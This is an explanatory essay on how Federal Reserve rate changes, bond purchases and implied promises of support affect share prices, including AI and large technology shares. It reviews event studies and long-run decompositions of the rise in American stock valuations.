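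A surprise rate cut can raise share prices by lowering safe interest rates, lowering the equity risk premium (the extra return investors expect on shares) or raising expected dividends. To separate these effects, Bernanke and Kuttner estimated how share returns, real interest rates and several other financial measures had tended to move together since 1973, then used those patterns to forecast what would follow a surprise. Just over half of the share-price response came from changes in the premium expected in later years, about two-fifths came from expected dividends, and very little came from real interest rates.

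This result lent credibility to the view that the Fed moves share prices mainly by changing investors' appetite for risk, but the result was never very robust. When Bernanke and Kuttner estimated the patterns using only data from 1989 onward, the part due to future extra returns fell to about 30 per cent and was no longer statistically significant. They also acknowledged that they could not distinguish a change in the risk premium from a market overreaction.

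Nagel and Xu object to the use of average patterns. Companies change their dividends slowly, so when share prices fall, dividends rise as a percentage of the price. High extra returns have tended to follow a high dividend yield. The statistical model therefore attributes the fall to a larger risk premium, even if a higher interest rate caused it that day.

Nagel and Xu's own method uses dividend futures, contracts that fix a price today for the dividends that S&P 500 companies will pay in a given year. That price reflects expected dividends and the premium for their risk, but not the safe interest rate, because the buyer pays only when the contract ends. The value of the index is the sum of each year's futures price multiplied by today's price of a safe dollar due in that year. To estimate how far shares would have moved if neither expected dividends nor the risk premium had changed, Nagel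 and Xu kept the futures prices from the day before an announcement and changed only the safe interest rates.

Across 149 announcements since late 2002, a typical surprise tightening lowered the S&P 500 by 0.42 per cent, and higher yields alone implied a fall of 0.28 per cent. Yields explained the entire fall in a related analysis that needs no dividend futures and covers all 221 announcements since 1995. Nagel described this as "a straightforward discount rate effect" in Chicago Booth's *The Conventional Wisdom on Rate Cuts May Be Wrong*.

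The daily figures are too noisy to prove this, because the margin of error on the unexplained third in the shorter sample includes both no effect from the risk premium and a large one. Half-hour windows give more precise estimates. In those windows, shares fell less than yields implied for three of the four measures of surprise that Nagel and Xu tried. This evidence from ordinary rate surprises supports the level claim but offers little support for the masking claim.

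The Fed can also affect the risk premium without surprising anyone about interest rates, for example by sounding reassuring. *Common Shocks in Stocks and Bonds* (Cieslak and Pang, 2020) tries to measure such effects from how share prices and bond yields move together. Good news about growth raises both, whereas easier monetary policy raises share prices and lowers yields, especially short-term ones. Changes in risk premiums affect long-term yields more than short-term ones. From 1994 to 2017, shares gained on average nearly 0.3 percentage points more on days of Fed announcements than on other days. The paper attributes nearly 70 per cent of this difference to falling risk premiums and 25 per cent to easier policy.

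The two results are compatible, because Nagel and Xu measured only the response to interest-rate surprises, and they accept that the premium may matter more in other price movements around announcements. Cieslak and Pang's finding is consistent with the masking claim but doesn't confirm it, because shares may really have become safer.

### What bond purchases did to yields and shares

Event studies consistently find that the Fed's bond purchases lowered long-term interest rates, but their estimates vary widely. *The Response of Tail Risk Perceptions to Unconventional Monetary Policy* (Hattori, Schrimpf and Sushko, 2013) summarises the early studies. In the first round of purchases, announcements lowered the ten-year Treasury yield by a total of 0.91 percentage points and the two-year yield by 0.34. In the second round, the ten-year yield fell by about 0.25 points. Yields on medium-quality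 corporate bonds fell by 0.68 points in the first round and 0.17 in the second.

Investors had largely expected the second round, which partly explains its smaller effect. Another estimate, based on which bonds the Fed bought, is that $300 billion of Treasury purchases in the first round lowered the ten-year yield by about 0.3 percentage points. The first round totalled $1.7 trillion, mostly mortgage bonds.

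These estimates imply that if safe interest rates fell by 0.25 to 0.91 points for ten years and then returned to their earlier path, the S&P 500 would rise by about 2 to 8 per cent, assuming no change in profits or the risk premium. The index rose by less than 1 per cent on 25 November 2008, about 5 per cent on 16 December 2008 and about 2 per cent on 18 March 2009, the three main announcement days of the first round. These daily gains are weak evidence, because share prices were swinging by several per cent a day during the crisis, and on 16 December the Fed also cut its policy rate to near zero.

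Hattori and colleagues also studied the purchases themselves, using weekly data from 2008 to 2012. Unusually large purchases of longer-term Treasuries were associated with higher S&P 500 returns, most clearly a week later. An effect of a few per cent from each round of purchases is plausible, but the event studies cannot explain why the market multiplied in value over the following decade.

### The Bank of Japan's purchases of shares

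The Bank of Japan supported share prices directly by buying funds that hold shares. Many of these funds followed the Nikkei 225, an index that weights companies by share price instead of total value. A company with a high share price could therefore receive far more support, relative to its size, than a company with a low one.

*Quantitative Easing and Equity Prices* (Barbon and Gianinazzi, 2019) estimates the effect of the Bank of Japan's purchases by comparing companies whose shares the Bank bought more heavily with those it bought less heavily. News about the Japanese economy affects both groups, so the comparison largely removes its effect. The paper's results show that the shares the Bank bought more heavily rose in price, and that the gain lasted.

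This is stronger evidence for the level claim than a jump in the whole market, because it is hard to think of another reason for the favoured companies to do better. It also shows that prices can respond to the amount a central bank buys even when investors learn nothing new about a company from the purchases. But the Fed does not buy shares, so any similar effect on American technology companies depends on other investors, who may spend their cash on something else.

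### The price of insurance against a crash

Option prices are better evidence than share prices alone of whether investors feel protected. A put option gives its owner the right to sell at a fixed price. If that price is far below today's, the put pays out only after a steep fall, like insurance against a crash. A call option gives its owner the right to buy at a fixed price and pays out after a rise. When investors fear a crash, puts that insure against one become expensive compared with similar calls.

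Hattori and colleagues tracked this difference for the S&P 500 around 17 Fed announcements about bond purchases and future interest rates. Insurance against a crash was on average 8 to 10 per cent cheaper in the ten trading days after an announcement than in the ten days before. One of their measures fell by about 17 per cent around the announcements of the first round of bond purchases and by 28 per cent around the 2012 announcements. The second round and the first exchange of short-term Treasuries for long-term ones had no clear effect.

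Ten-day windows also capture the effects of other news. The European Central Bank announced details of a bond-buying plan a week before the Fed began its third round in September 2012, so some of the relief that year may have come from Europe. In the version published in 2016, Hattori and colleagues attributed most of the effect to the Fed's guidance about future interest rates, and less to the purchases. Banco de España (2022) examined more than 160 announcements by four central banks, using one-day windows, and found that they affected the perceived risk of a crash within the next month more than the perceived risk within the next three months.

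The masking claim predicts cheaper insurance, but insurance would also get cheaper if the Fed had made a crash less likely. In *Whatever It Takes?*, Haddad, Moreira and Muir (2025) used option prices to work out how much support investors expected in good and bad scenarios.

Options with many different fixed prices together show how likely investors think each future price is, after an adjustment for their dislike of risk. Suppose that before an announcement, the options imply a 20 per cent chance that a bond fund will fall below $80, and that afterwards the same chance applies to a fall below $95. The announcement has then raised the price in that bad scenario by 19 per cent. If the middle of the range has moved from $100 to $104, the price in the ordinary scenario has risen by only 4 per cent. A plan to buy a fixed quantity of bonds should raise prices by roughly the same percentage in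 every scenario. A much larger rise in the bad scenarios suggests that investors expect the central bank to buy more if things get worse.

The method assumes that the announcement doesn't change how investors price risk before the purchases take place. When Haddad and colleagues relaxed this assumption for the Fed's March 2020 announcement, the estimated support shrank by about a third but remained much larger in bad scenarios than in others.

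### March 2020

On 3 March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the Fed surprised investors by cutting its policy rate by half a point, and the S&P 500 fell by about 3 per cent that day. On Sunday 15 March it surprised them again by cutting the rate to near zero and announcing new bond purchases, and the next day the index fell by 12 per cent. Rate cuts don't normally make shares less valuable, but these came with terrible news about the economy and may have convinced some investors that the Fed was alarmed.

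On 23 March 2020 the Fed said that it would, for the first time, buy corporate bonds. It limited the plan to investment-grade bonds, which rating agencies consider fairly safe. The prices of these bonds rose by about 7.5 per cent that day, adding roughly $500 billion to their value. The Fed started buying about three months later and bought only about $15 billion of bonds.

Investors expected much more support in bad scenarios than in good ones, which explains how such a small programme could have such a large effect. Using option prices, Haddad and colleagues estimated that in a scenario where the bonds would otherwise have lost 30 per cent, the expected support raised their price by 35 per cent, leaving a loss of about 5 per cent. Where prices would have risen by 10 per cent anyway, support added 1 per cent. The extra support expected in bad scenarios accounted for 53 per cent of the day's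 gain, or about $275 billion. If each 1 per cent of the market that the Fed bought raised prices by 5 per cent, investors were expecting it to buy about $500 billion of bonds in the bad scenario and $16 billion in the good one. The Fed's actual purchases were close to the lower figure.

Haddad and colleagues also used options on Treasuries and on insurance against corporate default to examine which problems investors expected the Fed to fix. Almost all the extra support applied to scenarios in which corporate bonds traded far below the value implied by Treasury yields and default risk. Investors expected help with a malfunctioning market, where sellers desperate for cash accept too little, and not with losses from corporate bankruptcies. Such a promise would do little for AI shares if they fell because customers stopped paying for AI.

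The S&P 500 fell by about 3 per cent on 23 March, the day of the Fed's promise, then rose by 9 per cent the next day, when Congress was close to agreeing on a relief law that included payments to households. The promise may have helped end the crash by making it easier for companies to borrow, and people often credit it with doing so because the market had its lowest close of the year that day. But a one-day window shows no gain in shares, and a one-week window cannot separate the Fed's effect from that of Congress.

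Haddad and colleagues applied the same method to other announcements. The table shows how much of each price change came from investors' expectations of extra support in bad scenarios.

| Announcement | Asset | Part due to extra support in bad scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| American bank rescue, October 2008 | Shares of financial companies | 46% |
| Fed bond purchases, November 2008 | Ten-year Treasuries | 2% |
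| Fed bond purchases, December 2008 | Ten-year Treasuries | 27% |
| Fed bond purchases, March 2009 | Ten-year Treasuries | 20% |
| European Central Bank, four announcements, 2010–2012 | Euro-area shares | 9–37% |
| Bank of Japan, April 2013 | Japanese shares | 11% |
| Fed corporate-bond purchases, March 2020 | Investment-grade corporate bonds | 53% |

Implied promises of support were common, but they mattered most in the bank rescue of 2008 and in March 2020, when markets were close to breaking down. None of these cases tests a promise to support American technology shares.

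The promise of March 2020 seems to have kept affecting prices after the programme ended. Afterwards, the price of insurance against a crash in corporate bonds responded much less to rising fears in the share market. This is some of the best evidence for the masking claim, though it comes from bonds rather than shares. Haddad and colleagues warn that such effects could encourage moral hazard among companies that issue bonds and investors who buy them.

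### Whether the largest technology companies gain more

Technology shares respond strongly to the Fed, as they do to most things that move the market. In Bernanke and Kuttner's monthly data, a surprise rate cut raised high-tech and telecommunications shares by about one and a half times as much as the whole market, and energy and utility shares by about half as much as the market. The estimates were too imprecise to rule out an equal response in all industries. High-tech shares usually move more than the market, and their response to the Fed was slightly smaller than that pattern would predict, so these data don't suggest that the Fed has a special effect on technology shares.

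Company size may matter as well. *Falling Rates and Rising Superstars* (Kroen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) compares the leaders of each industry, defined as the top 5 per cent of companies by market value, with the rest. Using interest-rate surprises in one-hour windows around Fed announcements from 1994 to 2019, it finds that leaders gain more from falling rates, particularly when rates are already low. With the policy rate at 2 per cent, a surprise cut of 0.1 percentage points raised the value of leaders by 0.53 percentage points more than that of other companies.

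The gain remained after Kroen and colleagues allowed for the greater duration of companies with high price-earnings ratios. Leaders' borrowing costs also fell more, and leaders used the cheaper debt to invest, buy other companies and buy back their own shares. Kroen and colleagues suggest that low rates encourage leaders to invest aggressively to stay ahead and discourage smaller rivals from trying to catch up. If this is right, low rates after 2008 may have raised the future profits of companies such as Microsoft and Alphabet as well as the price investors paid for each dollar of profit.

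When interest rates fall, the shares of industry leaders gain more than those of their competitors, but this advantage is smaller when rates are higher. Estimates based on Fed surprises imply that it disappears at a policy rate of about 3.5 per cent, below the range of 3.75 to 4 per cent that the Fed set in September 2026. Estimates based on all quarterly changes in the ten-year Treasury yield since 1980 imply that leaders still gain about 0.24 percentage points more for each 0.1-point fall when that yield is 5 per cent. The Treasury estimates use more data but mix the Fed's actions with everything else that moves yields. It is therefore uncertain whether further cuts would favour the largest companies today. Both sets of estimates compare companies within an industry, so they can't show whether AI companies gain more than supermarkets, for example.

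Research on AI shares themselves has mostly concerned news about AI. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) sorts companies by how strongly their shares are tied to AI, using weekly data on AI use from January 2024 to April 2026, and examines 29 releases of leading models. Shares with more exposure earned higher returns, even outside the weeks of major releases. Investors may have demanded a higher reward for the risk of AI, the opposite of what the masking claim predicts. But the high returns may also have come from investors raising their forecasts of AI profits, as the paper acknowledges. These explanations are hard to tell apart because the data cover little more than two years, a mostly good period for AI.

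### The jump of November 2025

The Magnificent 7 rose on 24 November 2025 after remarks by Fed officials, and the rise is often cited as an example of the Fed's power over AI shares. Krugman compared it with the brief rallies that interrupted the fall of technology shares after 2000, when investors trusted in the "Greenspan put", named after the Fed chair Alan Greenspan.

The historical estimates suggest that the remarks can't explain all of the Nasdaq's rise of about 2.7 per cent that day. If investors had gone from ruling out a quarter-point cut in December to being certain of one, the average response would have been a rise of about 1.3 per cent for the whole market and perhaps 2 per cent for technology shares. The actual change in expectations was smaller, because investors already thought a cut was possible and speeches couldn't make it certain. Much of the news also concerned whether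 the Fed would cut in December or a little later, and Bernanke and Kuttner found that surprises about timing alone have almost no effect on share prices.

Some of the rise may have been unrelated to the Fed. Google had released its Gemini 3 model on 18 November, and enthusiasm about it was lifting shares in Alphabet, its parent company. The officials also spoke at different times, so no single half-hour window covers all their remarks. The rise is consistent with investors believing that the Fed would protect AI shares, but also with their becoming more hopeful about AI after a month of losses.

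### What a short window cannot show

Share prices on the day of a rate decision can reflect news about the economy as well as the change in interest rates. On 2 July 1992 the Fed unexpectedly cut its rate by half a point, and shares fell slightly. That morning the government had reported a loss of 117,000 jobs. Ten of the 23 rate cuts between June 1989 and July 1992 came on the day of an employment report, and on those days the effects of the rate cut and the bad jobs news on share prices almost cancelled out. An event study that ignores this understates the effect of the cut. Measuring share prices over a half-hour window around the announcement excludes the effect of the employment report, but not the effect of what investors infer about the economy from the Fed's decision.

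The Fed's statements can also affect share prices more than its rate changes do. In May and August 1994 the Fed raised its rate by more than investors expected, yet shares rose because its statements suggested that further increases were not imminent.

Official support can affect share prices even when they react weakly to an announcement. If investors learned from the first bond purchases that the Fed would buy more whenever conditions worsened, share prices already reflected the value of that promise before the later rounds. Haddad and colleagues offer this as one reason later announcements moved markets less. For the same reason, researchers can't treat the sum of the reactions to every announcement as the full effect of official support.

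Investors also get news from the Fed between meetings. Cieslak, Morse and Vissing-Jorgensen (2015), in *Stock Returns Over the FOMC Cycle*, found that since 1994 American shares had earned their entire extra return over safe assets in alternate weeks, starting with the week of each FOMC meeting. They attributed the pattern to unexpectedly easy policy, partly communicated through informal contacts between Fed officials, journalists and financiers. Nagel and Xu agree that the pattern exists but trace much of it to bond yields instead of the risk premium. In either case, studies of scheduled announcements miss part of the Fed's influence on share prices.

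It is even harder to tell whether the effects last. Shares often move by about 1 per cent a day, and typically by about 8 per cent over three months, so a 1 per cent gain from a rate cut soon becomes impossible to pick out. Kroen and colleagues found that the relative gain of industry leaders took about 90 days to develop fully and did not reverse in the following quarter. Bernanke and Kuttner's model implies that part of the market's gain from a surprise cut disappears through lower returns over several years, but this is a forecast from average patterns rather than something they observed after each cut.

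Some of the Fed's influence on share prices may never appear as a surprise. *Monetary Policy and Asset Valuation*, by Bianchi, Lettau and Ludvigson, links long-lasting shifts in share valuations to infrequent changes in the way the Fed sets interest rates. Investors may need many meetings to recognise such a change, so no single announcement would contain much of the news.

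## How much of the long rise in share prices came from lower interest rates

Economists estimate that lower interest rates account for between about a seventh and almost half of the rise in American share prices from 1989 to the late 2010s. The Fed's bond purchases explain much less. A rough calculation suggests that they raised share prices by 2 to 14 per cent. The interest-rate estimates come from long-run accounting, which divides the whole rise in share prices among higher profits, lower interest rates and a lower equity risk premium. This method captures slow changes that event studies miss, but its results depend heavily on the choice of years and companies, and on assumptions about why rates fell.

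### What shareholders keep of a company's earnings

After inflation, the S&P 500 grew by 5.5 per cent a year from 1989 to 2019, not counting dividends, while the American economy grew by 2.5 per cent. Smolyansky (2023), in *End of an era*, looked for the reason in the accounts of S&P 500 companies outside finance. Smolyansky, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, split their profits using an identity, an equation that is true by definition:

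Net income = EBIT × (1 − interest/EBIT) × (1 − tax rate)

EBIT is earnings before interest and tax. Multiplying it by the first bracket removes interest, and multiplying by the second removes tax, which leaves the profit that belongs to shareholders.

In 1989 these companies owed about 3.1 times their yearly EBIT and paid about 10 per cent interest, so interest took $31 of every $100 of EBIT. Tax at 34 per cent took another $23, which left $46 for shareholders. By 2019 the companies owed more, about 3.7 times EBIT, but paid only 3.7 per cent interest, so interest took $14. Tax at 15 per cent took another $13, which left $73 for shareholders, about 60 per cent more than in 1989.

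From 1989 to 2019, earnings before interest and tax (EBIT) grew by 2.2 per cent a year after inflation, slightly less than the 2.4 per cent of 1962 to 1989. Yet net income grew by 3.8 per cent a year, compared with 2 per cent in the earlier period, when rising interest costs had held it back. Smolyansky attributes 58 per cent of the profit growth of 1989 to 2019 to EBIT, 19 per cent to lower interest costs and 22 per cent to lower taxes. Lower taxes, which Congress sets, therefore contributed slightly more than lower interest costs.

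Smolyansky calls the result a lower bound because the identity measures only direct effects, and lower interest and tax rates probably also helped EBIT to grow. But the figure for interest costs may be too high, because inflation shrinks the real value of a company's debt and reported profits leave out this gain to shareholders. When inflation was about 4 per cent in 1989, a debt of $310 lost about $12 of its real value in a year, so interest of $31 had a real cost of about $19. Because inflation was lower in 2019, the real saving on interest was smaller than the reported saving. A technology company with little debt would have gained little from cheaper borrowing.

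From 1989 to 2017, the value of shares in American companies outside finance, including private companies, grew by 7.2 per cent a year per head of population, after inflation. *How the Wealth Was Won* (Greenwald, Lettau and Ludvigson, 2025) uses a statistical model of the economy to attribute 14 per cent of this growth to lower interest rates. It attributes 40 per cent to a shift of income to shareholders, mostly from workers. Economic growth contributed 25 per cent, and a fall in the extra return that investors demand for taking risk contributed 21 per cent. A modest shift of income can have a large effect because profits are much smaller than wages. If shareholders receive $10 of every $100 that companies produce, and then receive $4 more at workers' expense, their income rises by 40 per cent even if output does not grow.

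Smolyansky found little sign of such a shift. Wider profit margins, measured as EBIT divided by sales, accounted for only 9 per cent of profit growth. But workers' share of the value a company adds can fall without changing this margin. Suppose a company with sales of $100 spends $60 on supplies and $30 on wages, leaving $10 of EBIT. It then moves some work to foreign suppliers, so that supplies cost $70 and wages $20. Its margin is still 10 per cent, but its workers now receive two-thirds of the value it adds to its supplies, down from three-quarters.

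### The rise in price-earnings ratios

Higher profits account for about two-thirds of the rise in the share prices that Smolyansky studied. The other third came from a 72 per cent rise in the price-earnings ratio, from 11.8 in 1989 to 20.3 in 2019. He argues that lower safe interest rates explain all of the increase in the ratio.

The ten-year Treasury yield fell from about 8 per cent to about 2 per cent over those years. To avoid exaggerating the effect, Smolyansky assumed a very high equity risk premium of 8 per cent and profit growth of only 3 per cent a year, including inflation. On these assumptions, the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate in the constant-growth formula falls from 13 percentage points to 7. That would raise the price-earnings ratio by 86 per cent, more than it actually rose.

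Part of the six-point fall was in expected inflation, so this calculation should also have assumed lower profit growth. Gormsen and Lazarus (2025), in *Interest Rates and Equity Valuations*, used professional forecasts to measure the real interest rate expected five years ahead. It fell from nearly 4 per cent in 1990 to about 1.5 per cent in 2023. With those rates and the same cautious assumptions, the gap falls only from 11 points to 8.5, and the price-earnings ratio rises by 29 per cent. With a more ordinary risk premium of 5 per cent and real profit growth of 2 per cent, the ratio rises by 56 per cent. Lower real rates could still explain the whole 72 per cent if investors in 2019 expected the ten-year real yield, then close to zero, to stay there for ever.

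Smolyansky concluded that share prices would grow by no more than about 2 per cent a year after inflation over the long run, because interest and tax rates had little room to fall further. The market's strong gains since then can't disprove a forecast about decades. But the forecast depends on earnings before interest and tax growing no faster than the economy, as was the case from 1962 to 2019, and people who buy AI shares at high prices are betting that these earnings will grow faster.

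### Three reasons for interest rates to fall

Even a fall in real interest rates may do little for share prices, because whatever lowered the rates can also hurt companies. Gormsen and Lazarus distinguish three causes of such a fall.

Interest rates can fall for three reasons, and only the third passes fully into share prices. The first is slower expected growth, which, as Cochrane explained, lowers interest rates and future profits together. The second is greater uncertainty. Worried investors buy safe bonds and push down their yields, but they also demand a larger premium for holding shares. The third is what Gormsen and Lazarus call pure discounting, in which rates fall while the outlook for growth and risk stays the same. This could happen because people become more patient, or because foreign savers send their money to the country.

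They write the long-run real interest rate as

r = ρ + γg − L

where ρ is pure discounting, g is expected economic growth, L is the effect of uncertainty and γ is the number of points by which the rate rises for each extra point of growth. They estimated γ from 932 observations in 12 countries, using forecasts of growth and interest rates, with option prices as a measure of uncertainty. It came out at about 2. They then subtracted the parts due to growth and uncertainty from the real rate, and treated the rest as pure discounting.

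Between 1990 and 2023, American forecasters lowered their expectations of long-run growth by about 0.75 percentage points. With γ at 2, that lowers the interest rate by 1.5 points. If companies' payouts respond twice as strongly as the economy to a change in growth, which Gormsen and Lazarus consider a reasonable estimate, payout growth also falls by 1.5 points. The gap between the discount rate and the growth rate then stays the same, so the ratio of share prices to payouts doesn't change.

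Slower growth and slightly higher uncertainty together explain about 1.6 percentage points of the 2.5-point fall in the American real rate. The remaining 0.9 points were pure discounting. In the paper's latest version, Gormsen and Lazarus (2026) attribute a similar share of the fall, 35 per cent, to pure discounting.

Evidence from other countries supports the distinction. Among the G7 group of large rich economies, changes in real interest rates since 1990 are almost unrelated to changes in share valuations, but pure discounting explains about 80 per cent of the differences between countries in how valuations changed. Gormsen and Lazarus didn't use share prices to estimate pure discounting, so the method doesn't guarantee this close fit. In Japan the real rate fell by 3.3 percentage points, more than in the United States, yet shares became cheaper relative to earnings. Japan's growth prospects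 had worsened so much that its interest rate should have fallen even further. But Japanese shares were in a bubble in 1990, and seven countries are a small sample. Pure discounting is also estimated as a residual, so it includes every error in the forecasts.

In the thirty years to early 2021, a Treasury investment with the same duration as the stock market would have earned as much as shares did. If share prices had fully reflected the fall in interest rates, shareholders would have received the same windfall as bondholders, plus an equity risk premium. Slower expected growth can explain why shares didn't earn that extra return.

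Although profits can grow faster than the economy, Gormsen and Lazarus found that forecasts of long-run US profit growth had fallen by 1.26 percentage points since 1998, more than the 0.5-point fall in forecasts of economic growth. Profits did rise as a share of the economy, but forecasters didn't expect the rise to continue.

An AI company's prospects may differ from the average company's. If growth slows everywhere except in AI, an AI company benefits from a lower discount rate without losing any profits. Gormsen and Lazarus found no sign of such an advantage when they sorted American companies into five groups by expected profit growth. Over three-year periods, changes in the ten-year yield had almost no effect on share prices in any group, including the fastest-growing. Fast-growing companies were unusually sensitive to interest rates only when the change came from pure discounting. A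 one-point rise of this kind went with a fall of about 30 per cent in the shares of the fastest-growing companies and about 10 per cent in those of the slowest.

### The Fed's part in the fall in rates

Much of the pure discounting that helped American shares came before the Fed's first large bond purchases. It occurred mainly in the mid-to-late 1990s and early 2000s, when foreign money was flowing into the United States, including from Japanese savers who had lost confidence in their own markets after the crash there. Capital flows explain about half of the differences in pure discounting across the G7. Gormsen and Lazarus also mention the changing age of the population, which can lower interest rates if more people are saving for retirement.

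Pure discounting in the United States has both fallen and risen since 2000, with little net change. Almost all of the further decline in the long-run real rate came from slower expected growth, which did little to raise share valuations. Bond purchases may still have supported valuations, because pure discounting might have risen without them.

Bianchi and colleagues give monetary policy a much larger role. They compared the Fed's policy rate, after inflation, with an estimate of the natural rate, the real rate at which inflation would neither rise nor fall. They classed policy as tight when the policy rate was persistently above the natural rate and easy when it was persistently below. In data from 1961 to 2017, they found two long spells of tight policy, from late 1978 to September 2001 and from April 2006 to June 2008. They classed all other years as easy. Asset prices were higher relative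 to the economy during easy spells than during tight ones. According to their model, changes in the way the Fed set rates caused two-thirds of the decline in short-term real rates since the early 1980s.

In most models a central bank can't hold down real rates for decades, because people soon adjust their expectations of inflation. Bianchi and colleagues assume that households learn about inflation slowly, from experience, so a change in policy can affect real rates for many years. When they instead assume that households expect whatever inflation rate the Fed is aiming for, changes in policy have no effect on real rates.

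The starting date matters as well. In the early 1980s the Fed was keeping rates very high to end high inflation, so part of the later decline was a return to normal. Over the full period since 1961, the real policy rate has little trend, while the natural rate, which the Fed doesn't control, falls steadily. The classification also matches valuations only loosely, because the first tight spell includes the technology boom of the late 1990s, when price-earnings ratios were exceptionally high. The Fed shifted to easier policy after the crash of technology shares and the attacks of September 2001, seven years before it began large bond purchases.

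The paper offers some support for the masking claim, since the equity risk premium was lower when monetary policy was easy. In the model, investors who have lived with easy policy for a long time forget that it can change, so they pay too much for shares and lose money when it does. But their mistake is about how long interest rates will stay low, and they are not counting on the Fed to rescue them from a crash.

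### Why the estimates differ

One of the largest disagreements arises because studies cover different years. Knox and Vissing-Jorgensen (2025), in *A Stock Return Decomposition Using Observables*, found that lower interest rates contributed almost nothing to the overall rise in the S&P 500 from 2005 to 2023. The index gained 144 per cent after inflation, and higher expected dividends alone would have raised it by 117 per cent.

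Knox and Vissing-Jorgensen, like Nagel and Xu, used dividend futures to split the price of the index into slices, one for each future year's dividends. If dividends due in year ten make up 2 per cent of the price, and investors raise their forecast of those dividends by 10 per cent, the price rises by 0.2 per cent. If dividends from year ten onward make up 90 per cent of the price, a one-percentage-point rise in the discount rate for year ten alone lowers the price by about 0.9 per cent. Knox and Vissing-Jorgensen took real yields from the bond market, expected dividends from analysts' profit forecasts, and the equity risk premium for the next two years from option prices. They attributed the rest of the price change mainly to changes in the premium for later years.

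Interest rates contributed so little in total because the ten-year real yield was a little below 2 per cent at both the beginning and the end of the period. At the end of 2021 it was about minus 1 per cent, and a calculation ending then would have attributed a large part of the gain to lower rates. Higher real yields later reversed that part of the gain and drove the market's fall in 2022. Lower real yields also explain how shares could gain 15 per cent after inflation in 2020, while the economy was still weak.

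The table compares the five studies.

| Study | Shares and years | Method | Role of lower interest rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smolyansky | S&P 500 companies outside finance, 1989–2019 | Profit identity and constant-growth formula | 13% of the price rise through interest costs and 33% through price-earnings ratios |
| Greenwald and colleagues | All US companies outside finance, 1989–2017 | Statistical model of the economy | 14% of the rise in value |
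| Gormsen and Lazarus | G7 stock markets, 1990–2023 | Forecasts and option prices | 35% of the US rate fall passed fully into share prices |
| Knox and Vissing-Jorgensen | S&P 500, 2005–2023 | Market prices and analysts' forecasts | Close to zero over the whole period |
| Bianchi and colleagues | US assets, 1961–2017 | Model with changes in Fed policy | High valuations in long spells of easy policy |

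Smolyansky finds 46 per cent, while Greenwald and colleagues find 14. The two studies cover nearly the same years, so dates can't explain the gap. Smolyansky attributes it partly to his exclusion of private companies, but mainly to the other study's model, which rests on many assumptions. The model's results have changed since a 2019 draft by Lettau, Ludvigson and Greenwald, which attributed 54 per cent of the rise to the shift of income to shareholders and only 11 per cent to a lower risk premium. The share due to interest rates changed much less, from 11 to 14 per cent.

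Most of the gap between the estimates disappears if only pure discounting is counted. Gormsen and Lazarus estimate that American share prices rise by about 19 per cent when pure discounting lowers the real rate by one percentage point. The fall of 0.9 points since 1990 would then have raised prices by about 17 per cent. Prices in Smolyansky's study rose to 5.3 times their starting level, which is equivalent to between ten and eleven compounded gains of 17 per cent. Lower rates therefore account for about a tenth of the rise through valuations, close to the 14 per cent of Greenwald and colleagues. Smolyansky's much higher figure holds only if the entire fall in nominal yields raised share prices, with no offset from lower inflation or slower growth.

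The studies also differ on the equity risk premium, which matters for the masking claim. Greenwald and colleagues attribute a fifth of the rise in share values to a lower price of risk, but they don't link it to faith in a rescue. Knox and Vissing-Jorgensen find that the premium contributed almost nothing overall after 2005. They also find that it tended to rise when real yields fell, but this may partly reflect their method. They assume that expected dividends in all future years change by the same percentage as analysts' profit forecasts for the third year. If investors became gloomier only about growth in the distant future, bond yields would fall, analysts' forecasts would stay the same, and their method would show a higher risk premium.

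### What bond purchases added to share prices

None of the five studies isolates the effect of the Fed's bond purchases on share prices, but multiplying three numbers gives a rough estimate: how much the purchases lowered long-term yields, the fraction of that fall that helps shares, and how much share prices rise for each percentage point that yields fall.

Event-study estimates for the first two rounds of purchases add up to a fall of roughly 1.2 percentage points in the ten-year yield. The middle case below uses this figure, assuming that any effect of later rounds only made up for the fading of the first two. The low case uses half a point, assuming that some of the reaction to the announcements faded or had other causes. The high case uses 1.5 points, assuming that the effects of the early rounds lasted and later rounds added to them.

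The low case also assumes that only 35 per cent of the fall in yields helped shares, the same share as for the decline in real rates since 1990. This is probably too low, because much of that decline came from slower growth, which bond purchases don't cause. The market's response to the Fed's interest-rate surprises is a better guide. Gormsen and Lazarus estimate that when a surprise raises expected short-term rates by one percentage point, the ten-year yield rises by 0.45 points, of which 0.29 are pure discounting. The middle case uses that share, 64 per cent. The high case assumes that the whole fall in yields helped shares, in line with Nagel and Xu's finding that yields can explain the market's full response to such surprises.

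The effect on share prices depends on how long yields stay lower. If each of the next ten years' dividends accounts for about 2 per cent of the index's value, Knox and Vissing-Jorgensen's formula implies that cutting the discount rate by one percentage point for ten years raises the price by about 9 per cent. Gormsen and Lazarus estimate that a permanent cut of the same size raises it by 19 per cent.

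| Case | Fall in ten-year yield | Part that helps shares | How long it lasts | Price gain per point | Rise in share prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5 points | 35% | 10 years | 9% | 2% |
| Middle | 1.2 points | 64% | 10 years | 9% | 7% |
| High | 1.5 points | 100% | 10 years | 9% | 14% |
| Permanent | 1.5 points | 100% | For ever | 19% | 29% |

All four cases assume that purchases lowered real yields as much as nominal ones and did not change companies' profits or the equity risk premium. They also leave out the Fed's cuts to its policy rate. The true effect was larger if purchases prevented a deeper recession, or if they helped large companies pull ahead of their rivals, as Kroen and colleagues suggest low rates did.

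The permanent case is hard to believe because the Fed's bonds eventually mature, and because its estimate of 29 per cent is more than the 17 per cent that pure discounting from all causes added to American share prices after 1990. The other cases support the level claim but leave most of the rise unexplained. The S&P 500 ended 2023 at about 5.3 times its level at the end of 2008. Without the 7 per cent added in the middle case, it would have ended at about 4.9 times.

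If discount rates are lower for only ten years, the resulting gain in share prices also fades without a crash, through slightly lower returns each year. After five years, five years of lower discount rates remain and about half of the gain has gone.

A temporary fall in interest rates would not have favoured technology companies much. If the discount rate is one percentage point lower for ten years, a company that pays nothing during that time gains about 10 per cent in value, compared with 9 per cent for the whole market. The difference is small because all payments after the tenth year gain by the same percentage, however distant they are. Technology shares would have gained far more than others only if investors expected lower rates to last for decades.

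A lower equity risk premium could have added as much again. If the purchases convinced investors that the Fed would limit their losses, and the premium fell by half a percentage point for ten years, share prices would have risen by a further 4.5 per cent. If investors expected that protection to last forever, the gain would have been about 9.5 per cent, more than the middle estimate for the purchases themselves.

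## Whether the Federal Reserve rescues falling stock markets

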